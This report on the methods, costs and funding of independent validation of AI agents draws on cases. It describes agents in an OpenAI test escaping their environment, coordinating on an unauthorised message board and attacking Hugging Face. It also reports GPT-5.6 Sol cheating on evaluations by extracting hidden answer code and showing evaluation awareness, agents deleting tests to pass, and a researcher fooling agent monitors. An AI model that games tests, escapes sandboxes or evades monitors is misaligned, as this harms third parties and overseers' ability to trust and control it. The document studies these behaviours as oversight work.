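Testers can always try another trick, so the plan should set the amount of effort in advance, perhaps two security testers for a week. The report should state what they tried and for how long, because "we found no way in" means little unless the reader knows how hard they looked.

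### Comparing the model with people

An error rate of 1 in 100 may be better or worse than that of the hospital's own engineers. To find out, the validator can give the engineers some of the same requests and have the pharmacists mark all the results without knowing who made each change.

The comparison is expensive because people work slowly. At 90 minutes a request, 60 requests would take 90 hours of engineers' time. Even then, it would be a poor measure of rare errors, since someone who makes one error in 100 changes would probably make none in 60. It would be a much better measure of how long the work takes and how often each side misunderstands a request.

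METR uses human working time to measure AI agents. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR calls this length the 50 per cent time horizon.

Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than timing them, but less reliable. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answers implied that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of this effect.

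### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records each step an agent took, including the commands it ran and sometimes its written reasoning. It can reveal that the agent passed a test by deleting the test, which the score would not show. The validator should read the transcript of every failure, every success that came suspiciously fast, and a random sample of the rest.

A small sample can reveal a common problem. If the agent cheats in 5 per cent of its runs, 60 random transcripts have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. Reading them takes 15 hours at 15 minutes each.

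### Judging the evidence: METR and the February risk report

A validator may agree with a company's conclusion and still find that the company's evidence doesn't support it. METR did both in its May 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

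Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and therefore could not fully automate AI research. It also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so a model that could not automate AI research would be unlikely to automate, say, weapons research. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could not set an upper limit on its ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

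METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives each main claim separate marks for how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, how well the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. METR also saw unpublished material, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some of Anthropic's checks for faster AI progress.

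The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would all have chosen it, and the results would have looked unanimously reassuring.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when their employer asks again. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question.

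METR also thought that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged low answers, because employees could tell from them that the results would help rule a higher risk level in or out. And it found gaps in the argument itself. Anthropic had not explained why AI research should be the first field that AI automates. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

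METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026) had relied on similar evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

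Evidence from public use is useful but arrives too late for anyone deciding whether to release a model or buy it on the first day. If METR had reviewed the report before the release, it would have had to ask Anthropic for much more information.

The review took nine weeks, from 6 March, when Anthropic shared its unpublished evidence, to publication on 8 May. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and a full draft after 39. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed the review to appear without redactions.

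METR wrote two versions. In the first, it judged Anthropic's report as published, and in the second it allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including one about the missing answer. METR published both and advised readers to use the first. This way, a developer can correct its mistakes and readers can still see that a reviewer had to find them.

Improving the survey would take little staff time. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people give any percentage, using neutral wording, and asking more employees. If each answer takes 20 minutes, asking 100 people instead of 16 would take 28 more hours. Better answer options matter more than extra respondents, because even a hundred replies to the old question would not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 40 per cent one.

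### Investigating an incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face

After agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded whether the agents had behaved this way elsewhere, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

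Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, interviews with nine OpenAI researchers, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the investigators found that about 1,200 had used the board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

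The best part of the investigation was its check for missing records. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15. They found three and OpenAI later found another three, but most were still missing.

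OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts. METR estimated that they ended up with a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the main week.

Any validator with a second source of records can use this method. The hospital's validator could take 20 faults that other customers have described publicly and look for each in the vendor's list of incidents. This would take a few hours, and if several faults were missing, the validator would know that the list was incomplete.

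Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. A transcript of two million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person would need more than 60 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

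These AI analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept an agent's account of its actions, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators, although they saw no specific case of this.

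Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised METR's report for its small team, its narrow questions and its use of an involved model as an analyst. One asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model, which would be a sensible partial remedy. Re-analysing a tenth of the material would cost around $40,000 at similar prices, and running a model with published weights on OpenAI's own computers would keep the transcripts away from competitors.

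The most serious limitation was that the investigators couldn't run the main model, and a second analyst would not fix that. OpenAI had shut the model down after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could report what the agents did and wrote, but they couldn't change the instructions or the task to see whether the agents still attacked. So their explanation of why the attack happened is less certain than their account of what happened.

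METR put these limits in the main report, with estimates of how much was missing. The hospital's validator should similarly list what nobody could test, why, and which conclusions this affects. For example, it might write: "We could not test the language model without the vendor's filter, so we do not know how much the agent's safety depends on that filter." The list takes half a day to write if the validator has kept notes.

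### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different estimates from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

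| How cheating counts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much partly because the time horizon can lie far beyond the longest task in the test. Suppose that each doubling of a task's length reduces the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount, and that a model succeeds on 90 per cent of one-hour tasks and completes 40 per cent of 16-hour tasks without cheating. The line through those two points reaches 50 per cent at about 10 hours, which is the estimated time horizon. If the model also passes another 30 per cent of the 16-hour tasks by cheating, and those runs count as successes, its score on them rises to 70 per cent and the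 estimate rises to about 91 hours, roughly nine times as long.

Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The model had also cheated on some tasks more than others, so the remaining tasks were no longer representative.

How to score a run in which the agent cheats depends on the claim being tested. The run is a failure if a hospital wants to know whether the agent does useful work. But for a validator testing whether the model could do harm, the same run may show considerable skill, although being able to cheat on a long task isn't the same as being able to complete it.

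METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It concluded from other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable but a weak substitute for a measurement, because it assumes that the new model continues the trend, which is partly what validation is meant to test.

A validator can detect the problem by calculating the result under every reasonable rule, which takes under an hour once someone has identified the cheating runs. Identifying them takes most of the time. If the hospital's validator flags 30 of 300 runs and two people each spend 20 minutes on every flagged run, checking them takes 20 hours of staff time. Clearer instructions might also reduce the cheating, since METR thinks the rate depends partly on how evaluators word the task.

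### Faulty tests

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a newer set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and warns that such flaws can distort decisions about safety.

The tasks in the coding test came from real software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

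These faults push scores in opposite directions. If 30 per cent of tasks rejected every answer, a perfect agent would score 70 per cent, and one that could solve 90 per cent of sound tasks would score 63 per cent. An agent that copied solutions would score higher than it could through its own ability. Adding a fixed number of points can't correct for both faults, because they affect some models more than others.

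A validator should suspect a task if several good agents all fail it, or if two experts disagree about the right answer. The best check is to have someone who didn't write the tasks attempt a sample of them, using only the written instructions. That person should also give the scorer one answer known to be right and one known to be wrong. Checking 50 of the hospital's 300 requests, at half an hour each, takes 25 hours. Even if all 50 are sound, by the rule of three up to about 6 per cent of the full set could still be faulty.

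Faulty tasks also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. In OpenAI's hacking test, agents could not attack an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs by the permitted route, according to the test's creators. METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat the scorer, which is how they found the message board. Spending a few days removing the impossible tasks might have prevented some of this, although METR notes that they aren't always easy to identify.

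### Models that recognise a test

An AI system shows evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being evaluated. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the results will be too favourable. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. That is evidence that the model could recognise some tests, but it doesn't show how much recognising them changed its behaviour.

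Sol cheated and concealed things clumsily enough for people to notice. This reassured METR somewhat, because it thought OpenAI would probably also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean either that the developer had fixed the problem or that the model had become better at hiding it. METR wrote that a test before release can't distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

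A validator can at least check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, though the absence of any mention proves little. METR has also published MALT, a dataset with examples of models cheating and deliberately underperforming. Validators can use it to check whether their monitoring catches such behaviour.

Comparing tests with real use gives stronger evidence. Suppose the agent makes no dosage errors in 300 test changes and six in 300 similar changes during its first month at work. The engineer catches all six. If the true error rates were the same, the chance of all six errors falling in the second group would be only about 1 in 64. The difference might have another cause, such as harder requests, but it would justify a closer look.

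If two pharmacists each spend five minutes on every live change, this check takes 50 hours. Making the tests more realistic takes less time. The validator can use real requests, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and mix them in with ordinary work on the copied system. This makes a test harder for the model to detect, but the model may still detect it.

### Tests that cause harm

Testing can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. OpenAI (2026) says that the attack on Hugging Face occurred during "routine testing" of a research model's hacking ability. The agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, and Fortune reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking another company. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face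 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI had a warning on 4 July, when, according to METR's investigation, heavy activity by agents caused a failure in one of its internal systems. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations, worked on the weakness it had found and replaced the affected system, but it didn't make sure that the agents couldn't find another route out of the test. On 7 July it approved a restart with tens of thousands of agents. By the next day some of them had found new ways to communicate, and the attack began on 11 July.

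It would have been safer to restart with a few dozen agents and have someone read their transcripts before launching the rest. That would have taken perhaps a day or two. The agents achieved some things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, so a small group might not have revealed everything, and the number should grow in stages.

The hospital's validator should test the agent on a copy of the hospital's systems with invented patients, no working passwords and no connection to the live network or the internet. Two engineers might need a week to build this copy. Before the main test, a security tester should spend a day trying to break out of it, because a setting that looks correct may not work.

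Someone also needs to watch the test and have the authority to stop it without asking the vendor. Five days of continuous testing would require 120 hours of cover, which takes at least three people working shifts. If the agent runs only during an eight-hour working day, one person can cover the same 120 hours, but the test will take 15 working days.

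## What validation costs and how spending on it compares with building

Validating the hospital's coding agent would cost roughly $87,000, nearly all of it for people's time. The hospital's checks, from building a safe copy of its systems to reviewing the agent's first month of live changes, would take about 560 hours, or $84,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The 300 test runs, at $10 each, would add $3,000. A three-month validation of a frontier agent might cost about $2.4 million, because it needs more specialised staff, much longer tasks and far more computing power. That is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

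### Staff, experts and secure rooms

Evaluators who can test a frontier model are expensive because AI companies want to hire the same people. METR's job postings offered up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* An employer also has to cover taxes, benefits, managers and an office, so $500,000 a year is a reasonable guess at the full cost of an average evaluator.

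Domain experts, such as the hospital's pharmacists, cost less because a validator can hire them by the hour. Forum AI's expert interviews took several hundred hours. At $150 an hour, every 300 hours would have cost $45,000.

Human comparison groups cost more, but METR found a cheaper substitute when it studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR called the figure very uncertain. Recruiting 20 programmers to make one such improvement each would cost about $50,000 and give a better estimate, although most of the money would go on ideas that failed.

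Protecting a developer's secrets adds to the cost. METR brought in security consultants to investigate attacks on its systems in 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees computers and office space (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*), so Anthropic covered part of the cost of METR's work there.

Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so a three-month validation will probably have to repeat some tests after at least one update.

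### The price of running the tests

Published prices for running agent tests range from a couple of dollars to thousands, depending on what counts as a run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects several examples. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine sets of tests, an average of $1.84 an attempt. One pass through GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant has to answer by searching and using tools, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model. Caching, which reuses text the model has already processed, can lower that price.

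The software around a model can affect the cost of validation more than the choice of test does. Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison, found that the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. At that ratio, a test that costs $300 with one set-up could cost nearly $10,000 with another, so a quoted price means little unless the seller names the set-up.

Running a test enough times for a statistically credible result multiplies its cost by eight or more, according to daily.dev's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a summary of the Hugging Face article. Eight runs of GAIA would cost about $22,600. Evaluators can shorten ordinary question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in the same order, but agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

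Shortening a test saves money but is of limited use to a validator. A shortened test may show that one agent is better than another, but a hospital wants to know how often the agent it buys will be wrong. By the rule of three, showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would cost about $55,000 at HAL's average price. In the training contest, METR allowed its agents up to $10,000 a run, and 30,000 runs at that price would cost $300 million. For long tasks, the validator therefore has to rely more on examining controls.

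Scientific models can also be expensive to test, because evaluators may have to train them first. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes about 960 hours on an H100 (an Nvidia AI chip), and a full comparison of four standard designs takes 3,840 hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, those cost $2,400 and $9,600.

Hugging Face's article argues that such costs are making rigorous evaluation affordable only for frontier companies. This is plausible for a university group that wants to test every new model. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that the project had reached 26,597 attempts but has stopped adding new models for now. If evaluators published their raw results in a shared format, as the article recommends, others would not have to pay to repeat the same runs. But $40,000 would pay a frontier evaluator for only about a month, so the cost of computing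 is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an organisation that can afford the staff.

The price of the runs also leaves out the time people spend checking them. HAL's researchers found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did far better on one set of tests when they changed the software around it, especially after they corrected some grading errors by hand. They then declared that set solved, so someone has to write a harder one.

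### Which costs grow as models improve

The cost of human comparison groups grows fastest, because it depends on how long the tasks are. METR's estimate of the task length frontier models can handle rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At $150 an hour, paying one person to attempt a 4-minute task would have cost $10, and a 12-hour task $1,800.

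The validator also needs tasks that are too hard for the model, to find where the model's ability ends. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the true figure was probably between 5 and 66 hours. At $150 an hour, a single human attempt at a 66-hour task would cost about $9,900. By June 2026, METR was reporting that agents could complete some software projects that take experts weeks, at least where the result is easy to check. It had also run an exercise that simulated working with models able to do 200-hour tasks. Having three people attempt each of 20 such tasks would cost $1.8 million at the same rate, so validators will probably have to rely more on estimates like those from the training contest.

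Writing new tasks, running the agent on them and reading the transcripts cost more as the tasks get longer. The costs of negotiating a contract, interviewing staff and securing a room depend much less on what the model can do.

### A budget for three months

The budget below is for an outside team testing a frontier developer's new agent before release. It covers six evaluators because Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Figures marked (A) are assumptions. The other prices are published, but they come from different tests and may not suit this agent.

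| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 6 people for 3 months at $500,000 a year each (A) | $750,000 |
| Standard agent tests | 10 sets of tests (A) × $2,829 × 8 repeats | $226,000 |
| Long, open-ended tasks | 30 runs (A) × $10,000 | $300,000 |
| AI analysis of transcripts | Lump sum (A) | $100,000 |
| Domain experts | 1,200 hours (A) × $150 (A) | $180,000 |
| Human comparison group | 20 tasks (A) × 3 people (A) × 40 hours (A) × $150 (A) | $360,000 |
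| Secure computers, rooms and consultants | Lump sum (A) | $150,000 |
| Retesting after one update (A) | The 10 sets of tests again (A), plus 2 evaluators for a month (A) | $310,000 |
| Total | | About $2.4 million |

People account for about 58 per cent of the total, computing for 36 per cent and security for 6 per cent. If the full cost of an evaluator were $1 million a year instead of $500,000, the total would rise to about $3.2 million. Using 200-hour tasks for the human comparison would raise it to about $3.8 million. Dropping the human comparison would save $360,000, but the validator could not say whether the agent does better or worse than the people it would replace.

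If the developer supplied all the computing power free, the evaluators would need only about $1.5 million in cash. The work would still use the same resources, so comparisons of validation budgets should account for what the developer provides.

The developer's staff also have to spend time on validation. According to thezvi, two Anthropic researchers collected data, did analysis and met METR often for its study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. If each spent half their time on the study for its 11 weeks, at the same assumed $500,000 a year, their time cost Anthropic about $106,000. Anthropic may have been more concerned about the delay to their other work.

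The budget is for a team that already exists and has methods it can adapt. It leaves out the cost of recruiting, developing new methods and paying staff between projects, so an organisation that charged $2.4 million for each validation would probably lose money.

### What evaluators have to spend

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, CNBC (2026) reports, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Spread over three years, $71 million would be about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times the 2024 figure rather than five times.

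An earlier grant shows that headline figures can be misleading. In October 2024 The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on testing frontier models (RAND, 2024). If half of this was for METR, its share was more than all the contributions it reported for 2024.

METR's accounts also understate the resources it uses, because AI companies give it free computing credits (The Indian Express, *How do you measure an AI boom?*). OpenAI provided $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation, equal to about 3 per cent of METR's 2024 contributions.

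Two newer organisations have also raised money. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The target is about $930,000 a person, though it may cover more than a year. Vals AI, which sells evaluations, announced a $40 million investment round in August 2026.

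| Organisation | Money | What the figure measures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments raised over six months to August 2026 | Fewer than 50 |
| AVERI | $7.5 million | Money raised towards a $13 million target | 14 planned |
| Vals AI | $40 million | One round of investment | About 30 |

The three sums add up to $118.5 million, but this is not the field's yearly spending on validation. It includes money for AVERI, which campaigns for audits and studies how to do them, and for Vals AI, whose investors expect it to spend their money on building a business. It also leaves out Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio, the large consulting firms and the British and American government institutes.

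### The billion-dollar plans

Anthropic and Accenture have announced the largest sum for this kind of work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". Spread evenly, their investments would together come to at least $400 million a year, more than three times the total in the table.

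This is planned spending on capacity, which could include hiring and training people, writing software and fitting out offices, so little of it may go on testing Anthropic's models. "Expect to invest" is also a weaker commitment than a contract, and neither company has published a yearly schedule that outsiders could use to check its progress.

The companies also describe the purpose of the money differently. Accenture announced that each would invest at least $1 billion "in AI safety", which could cover much besides independent evaluation. Anthropic might count research on making its own models safer, and Accenture might count advice to other clients. The two sums could also overlap, because Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work. If Anthropic pays Accenture $10 million for evaluators, and Accenture counts their salaries towards its own $1 billion, the companies could report nearly $20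 million of investment for $10 million of work.

Accenture can afford its share, since $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. Even if only a tenth of the combined $2 billion went to evaluation, that would be $40 million a year, enough for about 17 validations like the one in the budget.

### Choosing what to divide by

Spending on validation can look substantial or trivial, depending on which measure of building it is divided by. The next table uses three assumed measures: $1 billion for a training run, $20 billion a year for one frontier developer's research and computing, and $700 billion a year for capital spending across the industry. Someone with access to a company's accounts could replace the $20 billion with the actual figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that developers have announced hundreds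 of billions of dollars in data-centre investments, but it gives no yearly total.

| Money for validation | Share of one training run | Share of a developer's yearly research and computing | Share of the industry's yearly capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-month validation, $2.4 million | 0.24% | 0.012% | 0.0003% |
| Six validations a year, $14.3 million | 1.4% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| METR's commitments, $71 million | 7% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
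| Anthropic's own planned investment, $200 million a year | 20% | 1% | 0.03% |

Comparing the cost of one validation with the cost of one training run shows whether outside testing would make a model much more expensive. On these figures, validation would add about a quarter of 1 per cent. Its share of the full cost of building the model would be smaller still, because the cost of a training run usually excludes researchers' salaries, failed experiments and earlier, smaller models.

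A developer's yearly spending on research and computing is a better measure of the cost of building, and it has to be compared with the cost of all outside validation of that developer's models in the same year. Six validations, one for each new model, would cost 0.07 per cent of the assumed $20 billion. Computing spending also includes the cost of serving customers, which should ideally be left out. If that were half of the $20 billion, validation's share would double to 0.14 per cent.

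Capital spending is the worst of the three measures for this purpose. Data centres train models and also run customers' software, and their owners will use the buildings and chips for years. Critics who compare METR's budget with the industry's data-centre spending overstate the gap between validation and building, because most of the data-centre spending doesn't pay for making models.

The 20 per cent in the table, by contrast, is too high, because it compares a year's planned investment in all kinds of capacity with the cost of a single model. METR's 7 per cent is also too high, because its money has to cover several developers and probably several years. If four developers each spent $20 billion a year, $24 million would be 0.03 per cent of their combined $80 billion. Even if the rest of the field, including the government institutes, spent $300 million a year on validation, the total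 would be about 0.4 per cent.

Developers who build products on top of existing models report spending a much higher share of their effort on their own checking. Willison (2025) quotes Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on AI evaluation with Shreya Shankar, as saying that evaluation took 60 to 80 per cent of the effort on projects the two had worked on. The figure is similar to the half of project time that chip companies spend on checking. It comes from two people's experience and includes no outside checking, but it suggests that testing is already a large part of AI builders' work. Husain compares evaluation to debugging, which is part of development and has no separate budget.

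### How quickly the field could grow

At the budget's prices, spending $1 billion on validation, as much as on a single $1 billion training run, would pay for about 420 validations a year and require about 700 full-time evaluators. METR, AVERI and Vals AI together have fewer than 100 staff, including people who do other work. If the number of evaluators started at 100 and doubled every year, it would reach 700 in almost three years. Matching a developer's assumed spending of $20 billion a year would require about 14,000 evaluators, a number the same growth would reach in about seven years.

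METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money, according to Business Standard. METR had about 30 people in April 2026 and still fewer than 50 in October, after hiring graduates of leading doctoral programmes and making some contractors full-time employees. Growth of up to 60 per cent in six months is fast for a research organisation, but funders can increase a budget much faster. Vals AI grew more quickly than METR, from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, perhaps because it is easier to teach people to run established tests than to investigate new risks.

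AI companies also hire away the people who might judge them. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists economists and philosophers who left universities for AI companies in 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times what professors in such fields typically earn. Hashim thinks access to the companies' work may attract people even more than the pay does. If so, embedding evaluators in AI companies could help evaluation organisations keep staff, who would no longer have to join a company to see how it builds its models.

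A sudden increase in funding would therefore probably raise salaries before it produced many more validations. But evaluators' time accounts for only about 35 per cent of the worked budget. Funders could more quickly buy computing power, pay programmers for human comparisons, hire pharmacists or other experts, and commission new sets of tests. The existing evaluators would have to supervise all this, which limits how much of it the field could use. If each could oversee twice as much outside work, the field might usefully spend an extra $1.5 million or so on each three-month validation without hiring anyone permanently.

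A rise in validation spending from tens of millions of dollars a year to a few hundred million seems manageable over several years, especially if much of the money goes to training people and building tests that others can use. Evaluators could not usefully spend billions next year, because they would have to hire people who had never tested a frontier model, and nobody has yet set up a way to certify that such people are competent.

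### What six people can cover

When Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In comments published by Global Security Mag, he said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important material unread. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach but can say little about the rest.

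A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic had 3,000 employees in late 2025, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). If each wrote just one page a week that mattered to an evaluator, they would produce 39,000 pages in three months. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 1,300 hours, or about 40 per cent of the six evaluators' working time, before they had interviewed anyone or run a test.

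Others welcomed the arrangement. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, called it the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoped it would become standard. Krell also preferred it to having no evaluators inside, but thought outsiders should treat it as a pilot.

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows how much a small team can do when it concentrates on one question. In 11 weeks, a team of six, not necessarily the same people throughout, conducted about 15 interviews, analysed data that included staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents, and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic withheld a few pieces of relevant information it considered too sensitive.

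Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR calculated 1.97 from internal figures, which left almost no margin. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one. It based this on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. METR had investigated the right question before Anthropic announced its conclusion, though that doesn't prove METR changed the company's mind.

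Outsiders have still disagreed with METR. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one recent model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the test scores suggest progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. A larger team could have analysed the figures in more ways, but could not have settled this dispute in public without permission to publish the evidence.

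Even one person can find an important weakness. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, a researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a hostile AI model might, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

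OpenAI has handled the coverage problem by splitting the work into narrower questions. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's six people will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. At the assumed rate, four months of their time would cost about $1 million. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and the two organisations plan about eight more weeks in early 2027. Small teams can reasonably take on questions of this size. But as Zvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Adding people to the existing teams would not fill that gap unless OpenAI also widened their scope.

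## Who pays the validator

The hospital would pay for the validation, and it has little to gain from a lenient report because its own patients would receive the wrong doses. A frontier model has no such buyer, because each of its millions of users would rather read a published finding for free than help pay for it. The money for outside checking therefore comes mostly from developers, donors and governments.

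### How the source of money can bias a finding

Under the issuer-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own assessor. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this rewards leniency, because assessors want repeat business. Suppose an assessor earns $200,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report has a 50 per cent chance of ending the contract, publishing it costs the assessor an expected $500,000. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but the incentive remains because the assessor could still lose future contracts.

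The pressure is greatest on evaluators with few clients. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many AI assessors are small and may come to rely on a single company.

A developer can also obtain a misleading report from honest evaluators by hiring several and publishing only the best result. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one evaluator's tests by mistake. If five evaluators test it independently, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A public register that listed every validation before it started would let readers see how many reports the developer left out.

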